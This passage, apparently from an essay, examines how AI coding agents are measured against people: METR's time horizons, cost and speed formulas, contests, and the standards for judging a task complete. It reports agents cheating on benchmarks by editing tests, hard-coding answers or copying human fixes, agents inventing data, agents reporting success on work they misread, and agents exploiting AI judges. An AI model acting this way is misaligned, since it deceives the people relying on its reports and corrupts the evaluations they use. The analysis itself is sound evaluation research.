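The same dependence appears on tests that METR didn't design. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs, and concludes that the resulting horizons depend on the human baseline chosen, the kind of task and the mix of attempts available for each model. Horizons from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, even when they are calculated with the same formula.

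Familiarity with the code probably matters as much as skill. Because its baseliners come to each task without background, METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. The bug from the start of this section takes a stranger three hours and the regular programmer half an hour. An agent that can reliably fix such bugs saves three hours for a company that would otherwise have hired a contractor. If the regular programmer is available, the agent saves at most half an hour, minus the time she spends explaining the problem and checking the fix. For the same reason, METR says that an agent with an 8-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

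Pay can also affect the times. A person on an hourly rate earns more by working slowly, which makes tasks seem longer and agents seem more capable. A flat fee encourages speed, but it also encourages people to give up early on hard tasks, and an average of only the successes leaves those attempts out. METR asks its baseliners to hurry, so its times may be shorter than the same people would need at an ordinary working pace. Measuring the effect of pay would require giving two similar groups the same tasks and paying them differently.

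Researchers also have to decide which tools people may use. METR generally gives agents and people the same tools, though the two don't benefit equally from them. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, as it did on CORE-Bench. On the same set of tasks, METR measured a time horizon of 9.2 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4o in its old testing system and 6.0 minutes in its new one.

The hardest decision about tools is whether people may use AI. If AI assistants halve the time people need for every task, allowing them halves every agent's horizon. As the assistants improve and people get faster, an agent's horizon could stand still or even shrink although the agent itself was getting better. A baseline set without AI is better for tracking agents over time, because a four-hour task is still a four-hour task a year later. But fewer and fewer programmers work without AI. A manager deciding whether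 to give a job to an agent or to a programmer needs to know how long the programmer would take with the tools she actually uses, and an AI-free baseline will overstate that time.

### Failed attempts and estimated times

Some of the programmers METR times don't finish their tasks. METR leaves their attempts out of the average because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. This makes tasks look shorter than they are, since the average excludes the people who struggled most.

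Suppose one baseliner finishes in 2 hours, another in 8, and a third gives up after 10. METR's method ignores the third and records the geometric mean of the other two, 4 hours. But the third attempt shows that the task would take that person more than 10 hours. Even if she had been about to finish, the geometric mean of all three times would be 5.4 hours, over a third longer. Survival analysis is the statistical method for including unfinished attempts like hers, and METR agrees that using it would lengthen its time estimates.

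*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis posted pseudonymously on the forum LessWrong, found that taking people's failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28–47%, so a horizon of 12 hours would become 15 to 18 hours. This is an upper limit if METR is right that many people failed for irrelevant reasons, since some of the failures would then be weak evidence about the task.

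People also vary widely in speed. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Averaging several people's times reduces this noise, but most tasks have only a few successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that if all the human times were too long, or all too short, by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

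This random noise also inflates agents' horizons, which works against the effect of failed attempts. Some tasks are listed as the longest partly because they are long and partly because someone happened to be slow or an estimate was too high. An agent that solves one of them gets credit for solving a harder task than it did. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added extra noise to its task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers the correction very uncertain and can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction for the best models.

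Some tasks have no usable human times because nobody attempted them or too few people succeeded, so a researcher or outside expert estimates how long a person would take. This applies to 29% of the 228 tasks in the January suite. Estimates are far more common for long tasks, and METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. Estimates are less accurate than measurements. METR compared its estimates with the times that baseliners later recorded on the same tasks and concluded that 80% of estimates are within about fourfold of the true length.

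### Why the trend is sturdier than any single number

ErnestScribbler tried many variations of the analysis, and none changed the doubling time by more than 10%, because most errors in the human times affect all the agents alike. If every horizon is too long by a factor of 2.3, the number of doublings between an agent released last year and one released this month is unchanged.

An error in the human times that grows with task length changes the estimated doubling time. For example, if two agents released a year apart have horizons of 1 hour and 8 hours, the horizon doubled three times, or once every four months. But suppose METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, and the people who timed the short tasks would have needed 16 hours for the 8-hour ones. Measured against those people throughout, the newer agent's horizon would be 16 hours, and the doubling time would be three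 months. If the 8-hour figure came instead from an estimate that was twice the true time, the newer agent's horizon would be 4 hours and the doubling time six months.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger baseliners took on harder tasks, and asked METR for the data needed to check. METR reports a related concern from Tom Cunningham, one of its researchers. He pointed out that most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort how much progress appears to have accelerated in 2025.

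METR argues that an error of this kind would barely affect the doubling time, because its tasks span a range of roughly 10,000 to 1 in length. That is true for the whole period since 2019. The range covers about 13 doublings, and a twofold error at the top adds or removes one of them, which changes the doubling time by less than 10%. The same error would affect the recent trend more, since a year of progress at the current pace is only three or four doublings. The doubling time of 3.6 months is therefore less certain than the older figure of seven months, even though it comes from better tasks and newer models.

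### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the assumption in METR's curve that each doubling of human time is the same increase in difficulty for an AI. Under this assumption, going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is as much progress as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases.

Instead of assuming this, they estimated how difficult each task is for AIs from the results of 26 AIs on all 228 tasks. The hardest tasks are those that only the strongest AIs solve. They then drew a flexible curve relating this difficulty to human time. The curve rises fairly steadily for tasks under 2 minutes and over 30 minutes but is almost flat in between. A 25-minute task in METR's suite was hardly more difficult for AIs than a 3-minute one.

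An AI that learned to solve 3-minute tasks could soon do most of the 25-minute ones too, so its horizon would jump even though its abilities had changed little. The correction mainly affects models from the period when GPT-4 was among the best, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new estimates fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models in the data, the new and old curves are nearly the same.

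The paper's statistical model also gives each AI a general ability score that doesn't depend on human time. After rescaling, these scores are almost identical to METR's horizons, so the chart seems to track the AIs' ability on these tasks well, even over the stretch where the figures in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian warn, however, that longer tasks may bring new flat or steep stretches. METR is now adding tasks of a week and more, and someone would have to repeat the analysis on the new suite to find out whether going from one day to one week is a big or small step for an AI.

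### What critics object to

Criticism of the time horizon began soon after METR published it. Nguyen and Fithian cite several examples, including Nathan Witkin's January 2026 essay *Against the METR Graph*. They say many of the critiques are about whether the tasks resemble real work, whether a single number can describe how hard a task is for an AI, and whether human time is a meaningful and well-measured quantity.

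*How to game the METR plot*, a post written when Claude Opus 4.5 was new, argued that very few of the tasks determine the results for the best models. It counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered at the time, so solving one or two more would noticeably raise a model's horizon. The post also argued that the results are a poor guide to other work because AI companies train their models on the kinds of work the tasks cover, such as machine learning and cybersecurity.

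METR's data support the point about small numbers. About 15% of the January suite is public, including five long machine-learning research tasks. Removing the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of those five. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter. When METR moved from a suite of 170 tasks to one of 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

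Another objection is that METR's method leaves out people's failed attempts but counts every failure by an agent. If half of the baseliners fail a task and the successful half take 4 hours, it goes into the suite as a 4-hour task. An agent that solves half of such tasks has a 4-hour horizon and succeeds as often as the baseliners did, but the measure makes it sound half as reliable as a person.

An alternative is to fit the same kind of curve to the baseliners' attempts and compare it with the agent's. This would show at which task lengths the agent succeeds more often than the baseliners, and by how much. Suppose the baseliners succeed at 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 30% of sixteen-hour tasks. Their 50% horizon is then only 4 hours on the tasks that they timed, and an agent with a 12-hour horizon would be well ahead of them.

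Such a comparison is hard to do well. METR's argument for leaving out failures applies here too, because a contractor who loses interest or runs out of free time isn't showing the limits of human skill. An employee whose job depends on the result would keep going or ask a colleague. Researchers would need to record why each person stopped, and count wrong answers separately from abandoned attempts. They would also need one group of people to set the task lengths and another to measure how success rates vary with task length. Otherwise one person's slow day would raise a task's length and could also lower its success rate. METR has only about four attempts per task, which isn't enough data for this.

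The broadest objection is that results on tidy test tasks don't carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published about AI work inside their own companies. METR had not measured all the models, so Naam estimated their horizons from an index that combines many benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, these estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

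A gap that large is unlikely to come from the estimates alone, but it doesn't show that agents are 33 or 41 times worse at real work. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures on short tasks. If an agent fails 18% of five-minute requests because some are ambiguous or impossible, and still completes 60% of eight-hour ones, its 80% horizon is only a few minutes while its 50% horizon is over eight hours. The human times also differ, since the companies' tasks probably come from staff who know the projects and would finish them much faster than METR's contractors. The rest of the gap is probably real, since METR's original paper found that agents did much worse on messier, less structured tasks.

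### METR's replies and stated limits

METR has conceded many of these points, some before critics raised them. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but wrote in its note on the measure's limits that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. METR sees little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. It also warns that horizons vary between kinds of work. They are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. The method doesn't work at all for some collections of tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, and a model's chance of success.

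METR defends its choices about baseliners mainly by arguing that applying the same conventions to every model keeps the comparison between models fair, though other conventions would also have been reasonable. It regards the long-run trend and the forecast based on it as the main results, and the exact horizon of any one model as much less important.

In its note, METR expected horizons to reach one month of work, or 167 hours, in 2030, based on a doubling every six to seven months. That forecast has already needed revising. Starting from a 40-hour week in late 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027. To confirm this, METR would need tasks that take a person a month or more, and a way to know how long they take.

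## Measuring speed: clock time, human hours and cost

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long people take to do them, so it doesn't show how quickly an agent finishes them, how much of a person's time the agent saves, or what the work costs. Those questions require four measures: clock time, human working time, agent-hours and cost. The first two appeared in the bug-fixing example at the start. Agent-hours are the total running time of every agent on a job, so ten agents that each run for an hour use ten agent-hours in one hour of clock time. Cost includes people's pay and the AI provider's charges.

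### One job on four measures

Suppose a team has to update 12 parts of a program. A programmer who costs $100 an hour needs two hours for each part, or 24 hours in all. With agents, she spends an hour writing instructions and then starts three agents on each part. All 36 run at the same time for an hour and a half, at $10 per agent-hour, and an automatic test picks the best attempt at each part. She spends half an hour checking each of the 12 results. Two are wrong, and she redoes them by hand in four hours.

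| Measure | By hand | With agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time alone | 24 hours | 1.5 hours | 16x |
| Human working time | 24 hours | 11 hours | 2.2x |
| Clock time, if she works without a break | 24 hours | 12.5 hours | 1.9x |
| Money | $2,400 | $1,640 | 1.5x |
| Total hours, people and agents together | 24 hours | 65 hours | 0.4x |

A company that sells agents could truthfully advertise the 16x. Human working time is the more useful measure for a team that is short of programmers, and clock time for a team with a deadline. Delays can easily erase the saving in clock time. If the results sit for four working days before the programmer checks them, the job ends later than it would have by hand, although her working time is still 11 hours.

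Few studies record these quantities separately, but *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares experts working with and without AI, records each expert's active time, time spent waiting for the AI, and total time. On some tasks, the experts with AI can take longer than those without it.

### An 88% saving and what it leaves out

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, timed people and agents on the same 16 tasks. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each task, and let them use any tools they liked. Four agent set-ups attempted every task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands on two models. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, administration, writing and design. Only four were in engineering, such as fixing a faulty development set-up, so the study provides little evidence about writing software.

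The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and some agents invented data, for instance when they could not read scanned bills. But on the tasks both groups completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands cost $0.94 with one model and $2.39 with the other, or 96.2% and 90.4% less.

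Only tasks that both sides completed should be timed, since an agent that gives up after two minutes would otherwise look fast. The restriction made little difference here, as the saving was 88.3% on those tasks and 88.6% on all tasks. But it creates a selection effect, because the tasks an agent completes are the ones that suit it and so differ systematically from those left out. The 88.3% also excludes the time someone needs to redo the agent's failures.

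Suppose ten tasks take a person an hour each, and an agent spends seven minutes on each but gets only five right. On those five tasks, the agent is 8.6 times as fast. The person then needs five hours to do the other five by hand, so finishing all ten takes six hours and ten minutes, including the agent's 70 minutes. That reduces the speedup to 1.6x, without counting the time needed to find out which five were wrong.

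The cost comparison has a similar gap. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a person may still have to verify the agents' work, but the $0.94 and $2.39 don't include that person's pay. If the more expensive agent succeeds half the time and a freelancer redoes the failures, the average cost per task is $2.39 plus half of the freelancer's $24.79, or $14.79. Checking can then cost up to $10 per task, or 15 minutes at $40 an hour, before the saving disappears.

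The freelancers themselves used AI tools in about a quarter of their recorded sessions. Those who used AI for individual steps were 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results. The slowdown figure is probably based on only about three people, and Wang and colleagues suspect that less skilled workers were more likely to hand over the whole task.

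### Cost per attempt and cost per finished task

Benchmarks often publish the price of an attempt. The price of a finished task is that figure divided by the success rate, so it can be far higher. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 real feature requests for the iPhone app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. None of the set-ups completed more than 12% of the tasks, though the models are now out of date.

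| Agent and model | Price per attempt | Minutes per attempt | Success rate | Price per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.5 | $3.50 | 15 | 12% | $29 |
| Codex, GLM 4.6 | $1.30 | 13 | 12% | $11 |
| OpenCode, Claude Opus 4.5 | $9.33 | 8 | 2% | $467 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.1 | $0.02 | 2 | 6% | $0.33 |

The agent in the last row has a low price per finished task, but a low price can come with a lot of work for people. Tian and colleagues think this agent was quick because it failed quickly on most tasks. At a 6% success rate, someone has to check about 17 submissions to find one that works. If each check takes 45 minutes, that is over 12 hours of human work for every finished feature, compared with about six hours at a 12% success rate.

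An agent's bill leaves out more than the cost of checking its work. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) lists what a company pays for when it builds its own software with agents: implementation, verification, migration, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failures. Better agents may make implementation cheaper, but Malo and colleagues leave open how they will affect verification, maintenance and failures.

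*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates mixed teams of developers and agents. Teams with reasonably capable agents cost less than all-human teams in almost every scenario, but at realistic project speeds most of the money still went to developers. On average, 61% of the agent budget paid for security audits, code review and writing tests, and 28% for building features. These shares depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they fit the pattern in which writing code becomes cheap before checking it does.

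### The expected time with an agent

A short formula generalises the bug-fixing example. The programmer always spends time on instructing and checking, but she does the job by hand only when the agent fails, and the probability of that is 1 minus the success rate. On average, then:

expected human time = instructing + checking + (1 − success rate) × doing it oneself

Suppose a job takes a programmer four hours by hand. With an agent, it takes 15 minutes of instruction and 45 minutes of checking, and the agent succeeds 70% of the time. If the programmer does the job by hand whenever the agent fails, the expected human working time is 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 hours, a speedup of 1.8x. If the agent runs for 20 minutes and the programmer sits idle meanwhile, the expected clock time is just over 2.5 hours, a speedup of 1.6x. Comparing only the 20-minute run with the four hours would give 12x,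 because it leaves out the instruction, the checking and the jobs redone by hand.

| Success rate | Expected human time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 hours | 1x |
| 50% | 3 hours | 1.3x |
| 70% | 2.2 hours | 1.8x |
| 90% | 1.4 hours | 2.9x |
| 100% | 1 hour | 4x |

The agent saves time only if its success rate is higher than the time spent instructing and checking divided by the time the job takes by hand. Here that is one hour divided by four, or 25%. Even a perfect agent can't provide more than a 4x speedup, because the person still spends an hour instructing and checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares this limit to Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the part of a job you can't speed up limits the speedup of the whole.

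*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied nearly the same formula to 220 professional tasks from many occupations, adding the AI's running time. An expert took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the AI's version. OpenAI's GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, 90 times as fast as the expert, but graders preferred its work only 39% of the time. With review and redoing included, its speedup fell to 1.12x. The older GPT-4o's speedup fell from 327x to 0.87x, because graders preferred its work only 12.5% of the time, below the break-even rate of about 28%.

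Patwardhan and colleagues also considered a person who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. The expected time is the time for one round divided by the success rate, which raises GPT-5's speedup to 1.39x and lowers GPT-4o's to 0.46x. In the four-hour example, the expected time would be 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4 hours. This assumes that a new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. But Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's repeated runs on one task usually have the same outcome, so giving up early may be wiser.

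### What the formula assumes

The formula treats a failed attempt as worthless, although a programmer can often repair it or learn from it. When other experts re-examined the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker. Lijo therefore replaced the assumption of a full redo with a range. GPT-5's speedup is 3.56x if fixing a failed draft takes no time, and 1.12x if the draft needs a complete redo. A failed attempt can also take longer to recover from than a redo if it misleads the programmer.

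The formula also assumes that checking catches every failure. If the person with the four-hour job misses one failure in ten, 3% of her jobs go out broken. Her average time falls to 2.08 hours, and her recorded speedup rises from 1.8x to 1.9x, because she redoes fewer jobs. Lijo suggests reporting how many hours each broken job would have to waste to cancel out the time the tool saves. This is the time saved per job divided by the extra share of jobs with errors. Here it is 1.92 ÷ 0.03, or 64 hours per broken job, assuming that she makes no errors when she works by hand.

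Lijo tested how misplaced trust affects checking by having one AI model review financial briefs that another had drafted. In one condition, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer checked far less and missed the error in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment counted each missed error as ten hours of lost time, so the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later, on average. The experiment involved no people, though people who overrate an agent are tempted to check less.

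Another assumption is that an agent succeeds equally often on short and long jobs. Suppose half of the jobs take one hour and half take seven, for an average of four. If the agent gets every short job right and 40% of the long ones, its average success rate is still 70%. But all the failures are seven-hour jobs, so redoing them adds an average of 2.1 hours per job instead of 1.2, and the speedup falls from 1.8x to 1.3x. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the AI's win rates were highest on tasks under two hours and fell as tasks got longer.

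Finally, the formula needs an accurate figure for how long the job takes by hand. Patwardhan and colleagues used times that the experts reported themselves and other experts reviewed. For work on an existing codebase, the right figure is how long it would take the person who would otherwise do it, not someone unfamiliar with the code.

### Why the time budget changes the ranking

Researchers can also give people and agents the same amount of time and compare their scores. METR did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, using seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering and more than 50 human experts. With a total of two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. Each expert attempt lasted eight hours, so the 32-hour result for people is the best of several attempts.

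Agents started fast because they could write and run a first solution in minutes, while people needed time to understand the problem but then kept improving. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the same pattern across METR's earlier tests, with agents ahead on simple, low-cost tasks and behind as budgets grew. A company could therefore have chosen a budget that showed either agents or experts ahead.

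Newer agents make better use of long time limits. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 24 experts and 20 models eight AI research tasks, with up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip and 120 hours of clock time. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the human baseline, defined as the best expert attempt at each task. The baseline took 2.3 times as much computing time to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts, most of which was their pay.

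This result reflects the choice of experiments rather than coding ability, because the same coding agent wrote the code for both sides. The tasks also had quick, reliable scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the ratios for the two models they tested roughly halved. The stronger model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12, slightly ahead of the experts, to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drops were not statistically significant, and the experts never attempted the tasks with hidden scoring. Even so, RE-Bench is no longer good evidence that people outperform agents whenever they have enough time.

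The time budget also changes how the agents rank. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours, and reran six of the models with shorter limits. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 when time was short, but at the full limit Fable scored 54.6% and Astra 44.2%. Fable also cost less, at about $105 per attempt against $235 for Astra. In *Infrathon* (2026), where agents try to speed up AI software, Astra led after a quarter of the time budget and a Claude model led from the halfway point.

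An agent may stop well before its time limit. In OWE-Bench, Fable used 86% of its limit on average and the weakest model only 8%. Both agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) spent less than half of their API budget, and one stopped seven hours before its deadline even though its own AI reviewer had just rejected its paper. A headline about "an eight-hour task" should therefore include how long the agent ran.

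Researchers can also spend a budget on several attempts at once. Choosing the best of eight attempts at each task raised Fable's OWE-Bench score from 54.6% to 68.3%. Eight attempts cost about $840 instead of $105 and use eight times the agent-hours, but if they run in parallel, they take only as much clock time as the longest one. However, the best attempts were chosen using the hidden marking scheme, and an agent that chose by its own test results kept only about half of the gain. In *Infrathon*, splitting a fixed amount of computing time into four short runs worked about as well as one long run on the smallest tasks, but long runs did better on larger tasks.

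Since clock time hides these differences, METR has proposed comparing agents by what they spend to reach a fixed score, or by the score they reach at a high level of spending. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an agent. METR estimated very roughly that, in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 of human labour. If an agent gained 4% for $5,000 and then got stuck, its expenditure horizon would be $10,000, because a person would gain only 2% for $5,000 but would match the agent's 4% at $10,000.

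### Programming contests

Programming contests are the cleanest test of speed because every competitor gets the same problems and deadline, and a program marks the answers. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer for five hours. At the 2025 final, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11 (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025).

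The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won a longer contest that year, the heuristic final run by the Japanese contest site AtCoder, and OpenAI's entry came second. Competitors had ten hours for a single optimisation problem with no perfect answer, so a better program always earned a higher score. The result fits the RE-Bench pattern, in which people did better when they had more time and open-ended tasks, but it is one contest with agents that are now more than a year old.

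Competitors with the same time limit can use very different resources. In a five-hour contest, a team of three students can put in at most 15 human hours. An AI company can use the same five hours to run a hundred attempts at every problem, on as many chips as it likes, and submit the most promising attempt for each. Google said its 2025 ICPC system had several agents propose solutions, test them and build on one another's attempts. Giving each competitor the same computer for testing code doesn't remove this advantage, since the model runs in a data centre. The organisers would have to cap spending or agent-hours to equalise resources, or could at least require competitors to publish those figures.

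Contests also cover little of what programmers do. The organisers have already worked out exactly what each program should do. The programs are short, and nobody has to fit them into an existing codebase or maintain them afterwards. Instructing the agent takes almost no time because the problem statement is complete, and checking takes none because the judging program does it. A contest win is therefore evidence about the agent's 20-minute run in the four-hour example, but not about the other 2.2 hours.

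## Deciding whether the task was completed

Ordinary programming has no judging program like those in contests, so anyone comparing agents with people has to choose a standard for when a task is done. A looser standard raises the agent's success rate, which makes the agent look more productive. It also makes the agent look faster, because the formula for expected time depends on the success rate.

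The standards in use run roughly from weak to strong.

| The task is done when | Who decides | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| the agent reports that it has finished | the agent | anything |
| automatic tests pass | a program | behaviour that no test covers, unreadable code, missing documentation |
| an AI judge approves the change | another model | mistakes that the judge also makes |
| a maintainer would merge it | a person responsible for the project | bugs that appear only in use |
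| it still works months later | users and later programmers | very little, but the answer comes late |

The order isn't strict, since an AI judge that only reads the code could approve a change that fails its tests.

### The agent's word

Counting the sessions that end with a message of success is the easiest way to measure completion but the least informative, because an agent can misunderstand the task or pursue the wrong measure of success and still report that the work is complete. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

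A programmer's report that a task is finished is more reliable than an agent's, because she will have to answer for the change if a colleague finds a bug in it. Comparing the tasks each reports finishing therefore favours the agent.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, uses tests to decide whether a task was completed. It consists of issues that people had already fixed in open-source projects, along with the tests that came with each fix. Some of these tests failed before the fix and passed after it, while others passed both before and after.

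An agent receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it was before the fix, but not the tests. It submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The tests that failed before the fix show whether the agent solved the problem, and the others show whether it broke something that worked. The program counts the issue as resolved only if every test passes. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these issues from 12 projects. People screened the issues to remove tests that would reject valid fixes.

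When tests alone decide whether a task was completed, no one reads the patch. One issue in METR's *Research Update* (2025) called for a function that cuts a piece out of a text and treats an emoji as one character, even if the computer stores it as several. The programmer who fixed it wrote one function and 26 tests. The agent wrote two functions and added three checks that the inputs were of the right type. Tests that compare the returned text can't show which version fits the project's style or which will be easier for the next programmer to change.

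Tests can also reject valid solutions because, as OpenAI pointed out in an analysis of coding benchmarks, people write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change. This seems to be the rarer error on SWE-bench Verified. In a later study, METR had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue, though METR didn't choose the patches at random. By early 2026, according to Tessl, a company that sells a coding agent, OpenAI no longer considered the benchmark a good measure of progress among the strongest models.

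### Passing without doing the work

An agent can cheat on a test by editing it, writing code that returns the expected answers only for the inputs tested, or copying someone else's solution. In the 2025 study, METR hid the tests from the agent so that it couldn't tailor its code to them. But the projects were public, and in several runs the agent found the human fix on GitHub, so METR excluded those runs.

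Cheating adds to the completion rate in a simple way:

reported rate = honest rate + (1 − honest rate) × share of the remaining tasks passed by cheating

Suppose one agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and never cheats. Another solves 50 and passes half of the rest by cheating. The cheating agent's reported success rate is 75%, so it ranks above the agent that solved more tasks. It may also look faster, since editing a test usually takes less time than fixing a bug. Anyone who trusts the score will merge 25 changes that don't do what they should.

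The more often a model cheats, the more cheating distorts its score. Suppose two models each pass 70% of a benchmark's tasks, and every run in which they cheat counts as a pass. If one cheats in 1% of its runs and the other in 63%, they earned 69 and 7 of their 70 points, respectively, without cheating.

That calculation is a worst case, because some cheating attempts fail and an agent that cheats might have solved the task without cheating. Still, two models with the same score can differ greatly in how much of the work they actually did, so a ranking by tests passed should include each model's cheating rate.

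Researchers can detect cheating by reading the agents' records of what they did, but this takes people a long time. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that detected many cases of cheating. Researchers should check the human baseline in the same way, because human programmers can also find the published solution online.

### What an AI judge can add

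An AI judge can read a whole patch in seconds and comment on qualities that tests don't cover, such as documentation, style and needless complexity. METR left open how well such judges could replace automatic scoring on messier tasks. If they work well, companies can also use them to train agents on the qualities that tests miss.

Judging whether a change is good enough to merge is harder than looking for signs of cheating, which is a fairly narrow task. A judge built on the same model as the agent may overlook the same mistakes. Agents trained to satisfy a judge can also learn to exploit it, just as agents trained on tests can learn to exploit the tests.

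Before relying on an AI judge, researchers should have it and several maintainers grade the same patches, some written by agents and some by people. If the judge agrees with the maintainers about as often as they agree with one another, it can probably replace them for that kind of code. If it approves far more patches than they do, researchers should report its completion rate alongside the test results and not use it in place of human review.

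### What a maintainer would merge

METR has twice compared whether agents' code passes the tests with whether it is fit to merge. Its August 2025 study used 18 issues from two large open-source projects. These issues had taken the projects' own programmers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

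METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's patches and judged none of them fit to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not work correctly.

The researchers also estimated how long a person would need to repair each patch. The average was 42 minutes, and for the four that passed the tests it was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original work took. The 11 patches that failed the tests would therefore need about 48 minutes on average, still less than the 1.3 hours needed to write the code from scratch. A failed attempt may save some time, contrary to the assumption behind the formula for expected time. These estimates are rough because they come from people who didn't know the projects as well as the original programmers, and the 26-minute average is based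 on only four patches.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger and better study. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers either accepted each patch or asked for changes and gave their main reason for asking.

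Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing. On average, the share of issues counted as resolved was 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by tests. Maintainers rejected some patches for style or wordy code, and others because they broke something else or didn't solve the problem in the issue, despite passing every test.

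The gap ranged from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether that project has stricter standards or a stricter reviewer. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes if passing the tests counts as success, and about 8 minutes if the maintainers have to accept the patch.

All five models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better. Within the study, the main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that patches that had failed the tests were replaced by ones with, at worst, poor code quality. METR found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when it looked only at models that were the best available at their release.

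The right standard also depends on the project. METR notes that the two projects in its 2025 study are mature, with hundreds of contributors, and need strict rules on documentation and testing. A script that someone will run once doesn't need documentation, and passing a test may be enough.

### Human patches fail review too

A low acceptance rate for agents means little until we know how often the same reviewers accept human work. In the 2026 study, METR therefore mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

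That figure is striking because all of those patches had already passed a real review. But the maintainers thought most of the rejected ones were close to mergeable. They rated the human patches 90% of the way there on average, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

METR measured agents against the 68% acceptance rate for human patches. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, METR divides 34 by 68 and reports 50%. This adjustment shrinks the average gap between test pass rates and maintainer acceptance rates from 35 percentage points to 24. Measuring agents against a perfect score would have overstated the gap by almost half.

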